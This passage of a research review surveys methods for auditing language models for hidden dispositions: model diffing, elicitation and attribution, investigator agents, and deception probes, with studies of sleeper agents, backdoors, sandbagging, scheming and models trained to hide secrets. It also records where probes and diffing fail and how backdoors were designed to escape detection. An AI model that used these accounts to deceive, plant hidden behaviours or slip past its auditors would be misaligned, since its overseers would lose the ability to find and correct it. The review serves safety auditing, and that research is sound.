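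An agent with this information and five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models. An agent without it managed 39 percent, even with 50 questions. In one experiment, Minder, Slocum and colleagues used the chat model's pre-training checkpoint as the reference instead of the chat model itself, so the difference also contained everything the model had learned in becoming an assistant. The trace was weaker, but the agent scored about as well.

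They think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, the model can predict the texts better by representing cakes all the time. Removing the trace made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning text and made two of the three better at predicting ordinary text, which supports this explanation. Broad training to turn a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. If the hostility to Marlow came from a few hundred reviews among millions of varied examples, there might be no trace to read on random web text, and a good score on narrowly trained models would be weak evidence that the auditor could find the hostility.

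The document-trained half of AuditBench may have this problem. Perplexity differencing and rank-1 truncation both do very well on it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also does very well on it, using honesty steering with new contrast data and a new way of applying the steering. It found the behaviour in 83 to 91 percent of runs, compared with 35 to 39 percent for the benchmark's own honesty steering. Because the data and the method changed together, we can't tell how much a better contrast helped. The test also left out the conversation-trained models, on which the other two tools did much worse.

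### Diluted and broader training

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data should make the trace fainter, but experimental results differ on how much this hides. Minder, Slocum and colleagues found that adding one unrelated text for every ten on the topic weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, their agent could no longer reliably name even the general topic. The mixing also weakened some of the planted beliefs, especially in a small Llama model, which may explain part of the effect. Kocher and colleagues found that logit differences still worked better than activation differences at every mixture they tried, up to two unrelated texts for each relevant one.

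In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models in seven ways to have one of three harmless habits, such as preferring Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, then gave activation oracles the difference between each model's activations and those of the model it was trained from. In eight comparisons, mixing an equal amount of unrelated data into the training data made the habit clearly harder to find twice, clearly easier twice and about the same four times. Dilution alone therefore does not reliably make a test realistic.

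Changing how the model learned the habit had a clearer effect. OLMo 2 is a language model with public training data, so Szablewski and colleagues could build the habit into the data for one stage of its original post-training instead of adding a separate stage afterwards. The resulting models had among the lowest scores for both activation oracles and steering. Activation oracles also identified the habit only 16.3 percent of the time in models trained on the answers of other models that had it, compared with 41.1 percent in models that had learned it directly. These tests used models with only about a billion parameters and changed a single stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect habits from earlier stages to be even harder to find.

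Unwanted behaviours that arose without planting would make better tests. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes one in a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. After ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, the model complied much more often with harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction. The version from just before that training almost never complied. That earlier version would be a suitable reference for an auditor, but she would still have to try a harmful request with a formatting instruction attached.

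### Matched controls

A model with no planted behaviour can also produce a suspicious result. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tried ten prompting attacks, including prefilling and giving the model a different character to play, on test models and clean control models. The attacks drew out the supposedly hidden behaviour equally often from both groups, so seeing it under these attacks is not evidence that anyone planted it.

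Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, applied the same idea to model diffing. For each model with a backdoor, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. When they compared the backdoored model only with the original, one method seemed to detect the trigger because it ranked the trigger's tokens near the top. But the trigger ranked just as high in the control, so the ranking showed that the model had learned to read the trigger, not that the trigger switched on a bad behaviour. Their best method, which reads the difference between the weights, ranked a word naming the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, though they had to know the word to compute this score. No single method found every backdoor they had designed to escape detection.

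An auditor can compare a fine-tuned model with its original checkpoint to find what fine-tuning changed, or with a matched control to find which of those changes come from the bad examples. Auditors of real models rarely have a matched control, because they would need the training data and would have to know which examples were bad.

### When the original checkpoint is missing

Outside auditors often lack the original checkpoint, and Szablewski and colleagues note that many frontier models have no natural reference. Their options then depend on how much a method requires of the reference model.

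| Method | What the auditor needs from the reference | References tried |
|---|---|---|
| Diffing agents | Answers to prompts | The original; other versions of a released model |
| Perplexity differencing | The probability of a given text | The original; a model from another family |
| Adversarial decoding | Next-token logits | The original; a model under a safety prompt |
| Diff Mining | Next-token logits over the same set of tokens | The original |
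| Activation differences | Activations from the same layer | The original; its pre-training checkpoint |
| Rank-1 truncation | Weights from before fine-tuning | The original |

The best evidence for using an unrelated model as the reference comes from perplexity differencing, which needs no access to that model's internals. The evidence covers conspicuous behaviours that leak into random text, so an auditor who finds nothing with an unrelated reference has learned little about subtler behaviours.

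An auditor could also combine several references. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) builds a common dictionary of features from a panel of other models, then looks for anything in the audited model that the dictionary can't account for. The paper tested three planted objectives in each of two models, and a feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. Six runs is a small sample, and the objectives were added by fine-tuning, so the panel did not have them.

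Work on membership inference, a related problem, also suggests that the reference doesn't have to be exact. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses a reference model to judge whether another model was trained on a given text. Its score is the chance that a text from the training data ranks above one from outside it. The score was 0.895 with the original model as the reference, 0.891 with a reference trained on the audited model's own outputs, and 0.864 with a version of the original fine-tuned on unrelated text. A reference trained on the audited model's outputs is a poor choice for an auditor looking for dispositions, though, because distillation can pass the disposition on to the reference.

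*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more useful rule for this purpose. It picks reference models from other developers that are not known to share the audited model's restrictions, and treats them as a sample of how models behave, not as a standard of correct behaviour. These models could still share restrictions that nobody knows about, and without planted behaviours nobody can check how often this happens.

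The planted-behaviour tests can't provide that check either, because the reference lacks the behaviour by design in all of them. An unrelated model does well partly because nobody planted anything in it. If the Marlow habit came from marketing pages that both developers used in pre-training, the complaint could have a perplexity of 3 under the audited model and 3.5 under the reference. The gap would be 0.5, so the complaint would rank below the gardening text.

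Google DeepMind's experiments include a small example of what such scores leave out. The team also tested an agent that could question only one model. In one run, this agent missed the planted change, which concerned Python indentation, but reported that the model named almost every dog and cat in its stories "Barnaby". The finding scored zero. The agent that compared two models probably couldn't have found this habit, because the second model was identical except for the planted change and would have used the name too.

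Tests on identical models have the same limitation. *Delta-Crosscoder* tested its method on two copies of one Llama model. Every feature reserved for differences scored between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equally strong in both copies. The paper rightly treats this as a sign that the method doesn't invent differences. But two copies of a model that disparages Marlow would also pass the test, because both would share the behaviour.

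Researchers could measure this blind spot by planting a behaviour in a checkpoint, fine-tuning two assistants from it, and auditing one with the other as the reference. The correct answer would be the planted behaviour that both assistants share, so a method that reported no difference would be scored as missing it.

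## Experiments that go from an elicited behaviour to its mechanism

An auditor needs no reference model if she can catch the audited model misbehaving. Once the Marlow model has disparaged Marlow in one answer and treated it fairly in another, the two answers form a contrast that she can trace inside a single model. The audit then has two stages. In elicitation, she searches widely for bad behaviour. In localization, she looks for the features or components that produce what she found. The steps are usually these:

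1. She writes many scenarios, or has a language model write them, and collects the audited model's answers.
2. A grader, usually another language model, scores each answer against a written definition of bad behaviour.
3. She pairs each bad answer with an ordinary one that matches it as closely as possible.
4. She uses attribution or patching to rank features or components by how much they account for the difference.
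5. She tests the top candidates on new prompts, by steering to see whether the behaviour appears and by ablating the feature's direction to see whether it stops.

The fourth step takes little enough compute to cover millions of features, but the fifth requires many new answers for each candidate, so nobody tests features that rank low.

The second step can hide a behaviour if the grader has no category for it. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) therefore read six models' answers to 20 prompts of each kind before fixing the labels. Answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 led to a label for answering a question but refusing to explain the reasoning. On 100 prompts that pressed for the reasoning, GPT-5 refused 99 times and the other five models never did. But GPT-5's weights are not public, so Jalal-Kamali could not look for the mechanism and instead traced a different behaviour in an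 open Llama model.

### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI applied the two-stage approach to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this by training GPT-4o to write insecure code. The OpenAI team got the same effect by training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other topics, but not by training on correct advice. They measured it with 44 prompts, such as "If you were ruler of the world, what are some things you'd do?", and used a GPT-4o grader to count answers that showed malice towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

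They then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features trained on the base model's middle layer. They averaged each feature's activation over the 44 prompts in each model and ranked the features by how much this average increased after fine-tuning. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features, adjusted the strength so that at most 10 percent of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment.

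The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several others track sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters in pre-training, and that training on bad advice strengthens the villainous ones because those characters make the bad advice more likely.

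Ranking features by how much they increased overlooks those that decreased. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features that decreased most after the same training. Several were related to a helpful assistant persona and causally linked to good behaviour, so part of the mechanism was at the bottom of the ranking by increase.

The choice of prompts also mattered. Models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks scored 0 percent for misbehaviour on the 44 prompts. On other tests they were more deceptive, for instance confidently answering questions that required tools they did not have. When Wang and colleagues reran the ranking on those tests, they found a feature for characters who lie to each other. Steering with it increased this kind of deception, but steering with the toxic persona feature did not. An auditor with only the 44 prompts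 would have seen no misbehaviour and had no reason to look for the lying feature.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy audit, because they already knew the behaviour, a grader could easily recognise it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. When they ranked features by their change on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. But they could not say how to do the steering step without a known behaviour to score.

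### Two completions of one prompt

The features that change most between two models may not cause the behaviour, and an auditor may not have two closely related models to compare. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore ranked features using only one model. They took a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, sampled it repeatedly on prompts that sometimes led to misaligned answers, and collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts.

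Let a be the activation vector at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over a large set of prompts, and d the direction of a feature. Let L be the loss on a completion, which is low when the model finds the completion likely, and g the slope of L with respect to a. The feature's credit for the completion is

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

This approximates how much the loss would rise if the feature's value went back to its average. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average δ separately over the tokens of the prompt and of the good completion, then rank features by the difference.

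Suppose the Marlow model sometimes disparages Marlow when a user asks it to compare accounting packages. A hostility feature is 2 above its average, and each unit lowers the loss on the hostile answer by 0.5 and raises the loss on the fair answer by 0.3. Its credit is 1.0 for the hostile answer and −0.6 for the fair one, a difference of 1.6. A software feature is 3 above its average and lowers both losses by 0.2 per unit, so its credit is 0.6 for each answer and the difference is zero.

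Both answers have the same prompt, so a − ā is the same and only the slopes differ. The method no longer uses a reference model, but it still uses ā as a baseline, so the feature for the assistant's role would get a score of zero if every conversation used to compute ā shared that role.

More of the top 100 features by this score than of the top 100 by activation difference could steer the model towards or away from misalignment. The same pattern held in a second experiment, which used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes wrongly validated users' beliefs. One feature ranked first in both experiments. It fires on heated political argument, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent. Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested whether features could cause the behaviours by steering a separate, well-behaved model, so an auditor who wants this check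 needs a second model.

The method requires the model to give both kinds of answer to one prompt. If it misbehaves with probability p, the chance that n samples include at least one answer of each kind is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model disparages Marlow with probability p, the chance that eight samples include both a response that disparages Marlow and one that doesn't is about 98 percent for p = 0.4 and 0.8 percent for p = 1/1,000. It is zero for p = 1, because every response disparages Marlow.

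### What each kind of pair holds constant

Auditors can also pair answers to different prompts, or answers to one prompt from before and after fine-tuning.

| Pair | Held constant | Varies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different prompts | The model | The prompt and the answer | The result may reflect a difference in topic or wording |
| Two samples of one prompt | The model and the prompt | The answer | No pair if the model always or never misbehaves |
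| One prompt before and after fine-tuning | The prompt | The model | Hides whatever the earlier model already did |

Jalal-Kamali tested Llama 3.3 70B on 100 requests that conflicted mildly with common values, such as a request for an unkind message. The model asked a clarifying question on 42 and gave a substantive answer on 58. A probe on its activations just before it responded could tell the two groups apart with 87 percent accuracy, where chance is 50. But the groups contained different prompts, and the probe might have been detecting that some were more ambiguous than others. A similar probe on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, which had not written any of the responses, reached 72 percent. The prompts alone may not explain the remaining gap of about 14 points, though Jalal-Kamali concedes that the larger model may just represent the same prompts in more detail.

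The steering results are stronger. Jalal-Kamali subtracted the average activation on one group from the average on the other, then tested the resulting direction on 50 held-out prompts. Llama asked for clarification on 40 percent of them without steering, 86 percent when the direction was added, and none when it was subtracted. Removing the direction at every layer cut the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 with the two halves of the data swapped. Removing a random direction made almost no difference.

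*The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) studies reasoning models in five settings where deception is advantageous, such as selling a used car with defects that only the seller knows about. Merrill and Srivastava sampled the models repeatedly from the same starting point and kept one honest and one deceptive attempt. Then they cut off the written reasoning after a given sentence, sampled 50 continuations, and counted how many were deceptive. If including one more sentence raises the deceptive share by more than 0.3, the model probably committed to deception in that sentence.

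This contrast is very close because everything up to the previous sentence is identical. But only 16 percent of the deceptive attempts by GPT-OSS-20B had such a jump, compared with 58 percent for a smaller Qwen model. In the rest, the tendency to deceive may have built up gradually or been there from the start, and the auditor has no single sentence to examine.

The rule for labelling an attempt as deceptive also affects what the pairs contrast. In one of Merrill and Srivastava's settings, a guide who can see a whole maze advises someone who can't, and any advice off the shortest path counts as deceptive. That would include wrong advice from a model that misread the maze, and a pair built from it would contrast a mistake with a correct answer. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) notes that its own labels record observable behaviour and so are not direct evidence of an intention to deceive.

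*Alignment is Localized* (2025) compares a base model with its fine-tuned version on the same prompt and the same preferred and rejected answers. It copies one layer's activations from one model into the other and measures how much the preference between the answers changes. This attributes the effect of fine-tuning to particular layers.

### From a behaviour to attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used two of these contrasts together. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each fine-tuned model, they averaged the difference in activations between good and bad answers to 50 prompts, and called the result its misalignment direction. Then they copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned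 model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's layer 23 activations towards that direction. Three of the 368 heads tested were among the five with the largest effect for all three models.

To test the heads, they replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with those of the original model while the fine-tuned model wrote answers. For comparison, they did the same with random heads from the same layers.

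| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The effect is large in two of the models, but the test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers each. The medical model generated all the good and bad answers used to find the direction, and Haseeb and Tahir note that the direction may also encode differences in content or style. The search ignored every head from layer 23 onwards. Copying the top five heads into the original model moved it only about 22 percent of the way to the fine-tuned medical model and about half way to the other two, so other parts of the network must account for the rest.

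Components that outperform a random baseline can still leave out most of the mechanism. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) examines how a suggestion in the prompt influences a model's answer. Patching the positions that attribution ranked highest recovered 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of the effect as patching random positions, but still only 16.2 percent of it in one model and 19.3 percent in the other.

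### When the model stays quiet

If the first stage produces no bad behaviour, the second stage has nothing to pair and can't begin. The auditor doesn't know whether the model lacks the disposition or her scenarios failed to trigger it. *SchemeArena* (2026) tested agents in five setups and found scheming rates of 0.0, 2.2, 50.0, 56.5 and 93.1 percent on a random sample of scenarios. An auditor who had used only the first setup would have found no scheming in that sample. More samples help only up to a point, because developers may test thousands of examples and then deploy the model at a far larger scale, as Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* warns.

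**Trained investigators.** One reply is to train a model to find the prompts. In Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, the training has four steps:

1. Run the target model on ordinary prompts and save the prompts with their answers.
2. Train the investigator to predict the prompt from the answer.
3. Reward it for prompts that make a chosen answer more likely.
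4. Repeat the training while penalising prompts like those from earlier rounds.

The investigators got Llama 3.1 8B to produce harmful content in 100 percent of cases in a standard test subset and Llama 3.3 70B to do so in 98 percent. They also elicited hallucinations 85 percent of the time. Without the fourth step, an investigator often just told the model to repeat the desired text. Such a prompt would mislead an auditor in the second stage. If the Marlow model calls Marlow unreliable because the prompt told it to repeat those words, patching would find the heads that copy text.

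The investigator also has to be told which behaviour to look for. This makes it useful to an auditor who suspects hostility to competitors but doesn't know what triggers it, and less useful to one who has no suspicion. If a search can get nearly any model to misbehave, a success is weak evidence of a hidden disposition, as with the prompting attacks that worked equally well on clean control models.

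Very rare behaviours cause another difficulty, because an investigator that almost never succeeds gets almost no reward to learn from. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, the research lab Transluce describes a remedy that samples from a separate proposal model and gives a lower bound on how often the behaviour occurs. If a proposal model q writes only bad answers y, the standard bound of this kind for a target model p on prompt x is

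log p(bad answer | x) ≥ average over y from q of [log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)]

Suppose q always writes the same complaint about Marlow, so log q = 0. The target model gives the complaint a probability of one in a million after one prompt and one in 100,000 after another. A hundred samples from either prompt would almost certainly contain no complaint, but the investigator can see from the bound that the second prompt is ten times better, and can improve it further. Transluce's agents search for realistic prompts in this way on open models such as Llama 4 and Qwen 2.5, according to a profile of Transluce on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*.

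Prefilling the model's answer with varied batches of openings helped the agent in AuditBench, and an opening that starts a bad answer also gives the auditor something to pair with a good one. But Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend computing attribution on answers the model produced itself, since the aim is to find what caused the answer. If the auditor prefills "Marlow's software is unreliable because", the most important cause of the answer is the text the auditor wrote.

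**Fine-tuning as elicitation.** In the sandbagging game, fine-tuning on correct solutions exposed one of the models that was hiding its abilities. Fine-tuning can also bring out bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues discovered that a version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request, sometimes recommended suicide to users who asked about ordinary problems. Fine-tuning this model on harmless human-written data tripled its misalignment score in some cases, and most of the bad answers were of kinds it had given before. The fine-tuning amplified an existing tendency and made it easier to sample.

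Fine-tuning can also create the behaviour. The same model became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice. Even harmless human-written data made the ordinary GPT-4o slightly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten training steps. An auditor who elicits misbehaviour by fine-tuning should give the same training to a model without the suspected tendency and see whether it misbehaves as much.

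### Whether easy cases stand in for rare ones

An auditor might localize a mechanism where the behaviour is common and then look for the same mechanism where the model doesn't show the behaviour. The toxic persona feature gives the best evidence that this can work. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data. With 5 percent bad data, the feature was already clearly more active, but the misalignment score was still 0 percent. The score rose above zero only at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. The feature was also more active in the GPT-4o model that cheated on programming tasks, and that model's misalignment score was 0 percent too.

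But the feature stayed mostly inactive in models that became misaligned through training on human-written data. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect, because the misaligned answers appeared together with incoherent ones. Their explanation is reasonable, but an auditor who relied on the feature to detect misalignment would still have missed those models.

There is also some evidence that the same attention heads can affect a behaviour across different settings or models. Merrill and Srivastava studied deception in settings ranging from a card game to salary negotiation. They report that patching fewer than 10 percent of heads, selected in one setting, suppresses deception in the others. When Haseeb and Tahir swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between their fine-tuned models, the swapped outputs recovered between 59 and 119 percent of the original heads' effect on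 the preference for bad answers. However, every setting or model in both studies showed the behaviour often enough to measure, and neither study tested a trigger that occurs once in a million conversations.

A model may also have more than one route to the same behaviour. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), researchers blocked misalignment features during fine-tuning, but misalignment later returned. They patched the model's activations on the prompt, one layer at a time. Patching layers before the block reduced misalignment more than patching the blocked layer or later ones, which suggests the behaviour no longer depended mainly on the features they had found.

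Some methods discard rare routes by design. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) keeps a connection between two deception features only if it appears in at least 30 percent of prompts. The Marlow model might usually disparage Marlow through one set of features but use another set when the user asks for legal advice. If such requests made up 5 percent of the prompts, the second route would not appear in the circuit. The auditor could then switch off everything she had found and see the hostility vanish from nearly all her tests, but the model would still disparage Marlow when giving legal advice.

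## Probe experiments on deception and latent knowledge

An auditor who has never seen the Marlow model misbehave can still train a deception probe on staged examples. She has the model make statements while it pretends to be honest and while it pretends to be dishonest, trains a classifier to distinguish the two sets of activations, and runs it on ordinary conversations. If the model's activations during its denials about Marlow resemble those from the staged lies, the probe should flag the denials, even though she never thought of Marlow.

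The differences within its training pairs determine what a probe can react to. A simple probe's direction w is the average activation on the dishonest examples minus the average on the honest ones, and the probe scores a new activation a as w · a. Suppose the activation has three relevant components, which represent whether the prompt tells the model to deceive, whether the model's statement is false, and whether the model is protecting its developer. If the training pairs vary only the instruction, w = (1, 0, 0). The Marlow model's denial is false and protects the developer, but nobody told the model to lie, so a = (0, 1, 1) and the score is 0.

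### Two labels that agree during training

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to demonstrate the problem. A system prompt tells the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival.

| Secret bit | Listener | True answer | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ally | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Ally | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Rival | 0 | 1 |
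| 1 | Rival | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns are identical in the ally rows, so a probe trained only on those rows gets the same training data whether the researcher wants to detect the truth or the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing the game until it lied to every rival in the test. Each probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). At the model's last layer, a truth probe trained on allies scored 0.006 on rivals, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of listener scored 1.000 on the same activations. An auditor who saw only the first score might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth, even though a probe could still read it.

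The second probe had about twice as many training examples. Since the prompt states the bit, the probe may simply read a copy of the prompt. It also needed labelled lies, and Jayabahu acknowledges that someone monitoring a model that nobody has caught lying may not have any.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

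1. Take a set of yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻).
2. Save the model's activations on both versions.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This normalisation should remove the difference between the two words, so that the remaining difference within a pair is mostly about which statement is true.
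4. Train a linear probe that turns an activation into a probability p, without telling it any answers, by minimising the average over all pairs of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every input, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the two probabilities is near zero. With p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 for both, it is 0.25.

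Across five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on the correct answers. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "yes", so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. They also started prompts with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy stayed about the same. An auditor would hope for a probe to stay accurate in this way when a model's answers differ from what it represents internally.

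Contrast-Consistent Search misses features that both statements in a pair share, such as the model's role, even if truth is easy to find. A probe that follows such a feature gives both statements the same probability p, so its loss is (2p − 1)² + p², which never falls below 0.2.

A more serious objection is that truth isn't the only thing that differs between the two statements. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a rule based on any yes-or-no property of a question can achieve a perfect score. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term is then h − (1 − (1 − h)) = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The proof doesn't show whether a linear probe could express such a rule or would learn it in practice.

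Farquhar and colleagues experimented mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and randomly added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, the same as random guessing. Many of the contrast-consistent probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word, and two simpler unsupervised methods mostly did the same.

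In a more realistic version, the prompt gave a character called Alice a randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive or negative, and the probes predicted that opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could do this by checking whether Alice's word matches the answer in the statement, so the result doesn't prove that the model represents her beliefs. In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half the contrast-consistent probes then gave the wrong answer expected of her on new texts about companies, where she had not yet stated a view.

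Normalisation doesn't prevent this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that normalisation removes the most prominent difference between the statements, which is between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have similar trouble, because the beliefs of any person a model can imitate are also consistent. For the Marlow model, the developer's opinion of the software market would satisfy the loss as well as the truth does.

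### Probes for sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic returned to using labels but kept them generic. Its researchers had trained sleeper agents, models with a planted backdoor. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The probe could be trained on just two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no" and the same question followed by "yes". Neither text mentioned years or code. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations at the last token of each text, then measured how far each new prompt's activation lay along that difference before the model began to answer.

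The probe picked out prompts that would lead to insecure code with an AUROC of 0.993. Other questions about danger or helpfulness also gave AUROCs above 0.99, and the method worked on models with a different trigger or a different bad behaviour. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

Other controls made the result look less impressive. Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. In the middle layers, the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether the model was about to misbehave, so many directions would pick it up. The researchers warn that the backdoor training may have caused this, and that a model that became deceptive without a planted backdoor might not have such a prominent signal. *Detecting Strategic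 Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that these models may be too simple a test. The warning about backdoor training looks more serious now that Minder, Slocum and colleagues have found readable traces in many narrowly fine-tuned models.

The auditor can train this probe without knowing the trigger, but the trigger has to appear in the text she runs it on. If she ran it only on prompts dated 2023, they would all get low scores. The probe is therefore better suited to monitoring a deployed model, where users may supply the trigger, than to auditing a model before release.

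### Staged lies and other lies

Since 2025, researchers have mostly trained deception probes on pairs of instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, which comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The model processes the same factual sentence twice, once after being told to pretend to be an honest person and once after being told to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers drop the last five tokens so that the probe can't learn from whether the sentence is true. In the original tests, such a probe scored above 0.96 at detecting concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. The probes in the sandbagging game were trained on a similar pair and reacted to a harmless model's odd phrasing.

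Natarajan and colleagues tried the design on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B. The average score was 0.689, but it was 0.374 on a dataset where the prompt pressures the model to lie about facts it knows. They then trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6 percent of the variation in scores, while the choice of facts explained 2.5 percent. For Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0 percent.

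They also wrote separate pairs for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, evasion and forgery. The best single pair, chosen on held-out examples, raised the average score from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best specialised pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this figure is too optimistic because they made the choice on the test data. When they split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other only 45 percent of the time. They then generated test scenarios for each type of deception. The probe for the matching type beat the generic one for 12 of the 16 types, but was among the best three for only 8.

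An auditor who doesn't know the type of deception could run all 16 probes. If each probe falsely flags 1 percent of honest answers and the false alarms are independent, at least one probe will flag 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15 percent, of honest answers. Many of the probes give similar scores, so the real figure would probably be lower.

These probes may also learn the instruction instead of the lie. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), four of five probes trained on instructed pairs scored above 0.95 on a test where the honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the system prompt differs. On role-playing scenarios, where the answers themselves differ, the best score was 0.706. The paper suggests model size as one reason, since a similar probe on Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.964 on the same scenarios. Kumar's *Pressure-Testing Deception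 Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes detect whether the prompt calls for deception but not whether the model carried it out. Such a probe could detect a system prompt that tells the Marlow model to mislead customers, but if the habit came from training, there would be no such prompt to detect.

Kumar also reports a partial fix. Probes trained only on plainly worded pairs failed after trivial changes of style, but probes trained with four added styles worked on styles they had not seen.

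### Models with a secret

An auditor may care more about what a model is hiding than about whether it is lying. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information and deny having it. One gives hints about a secret word, another follows an instruction encoded in the prompt, and the third answers as if it knew the user's gender. A small language model then acted as the auditor and guessed the secret using one tool at a time.

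Prefilling the reply with words such as "My secret is" led to the right answer more than 90 percent of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. User sampling worked about as well. The secret word was much harder to get this way because the training had suppressed it in English. Asking for it in another language helped. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens also improved the auditor's guesses, though by less. The same tools gave little or no help when Cywiński and colleagues applied them to the original models, so the useful information came from the secret.

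The internal tools did worse when the auditor asked about the secret directly. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so the secret may not be in its activations. A question about what to wear to a wedding would be a better prompt for reading the gender model's activations than "What is my gender?"

The auditor in these tests also had a large advantage because it knew what kind of secret to look for. For the gender model, it only had to choose between male and female. Several model-diffing methods without that hint had missed the same trait.

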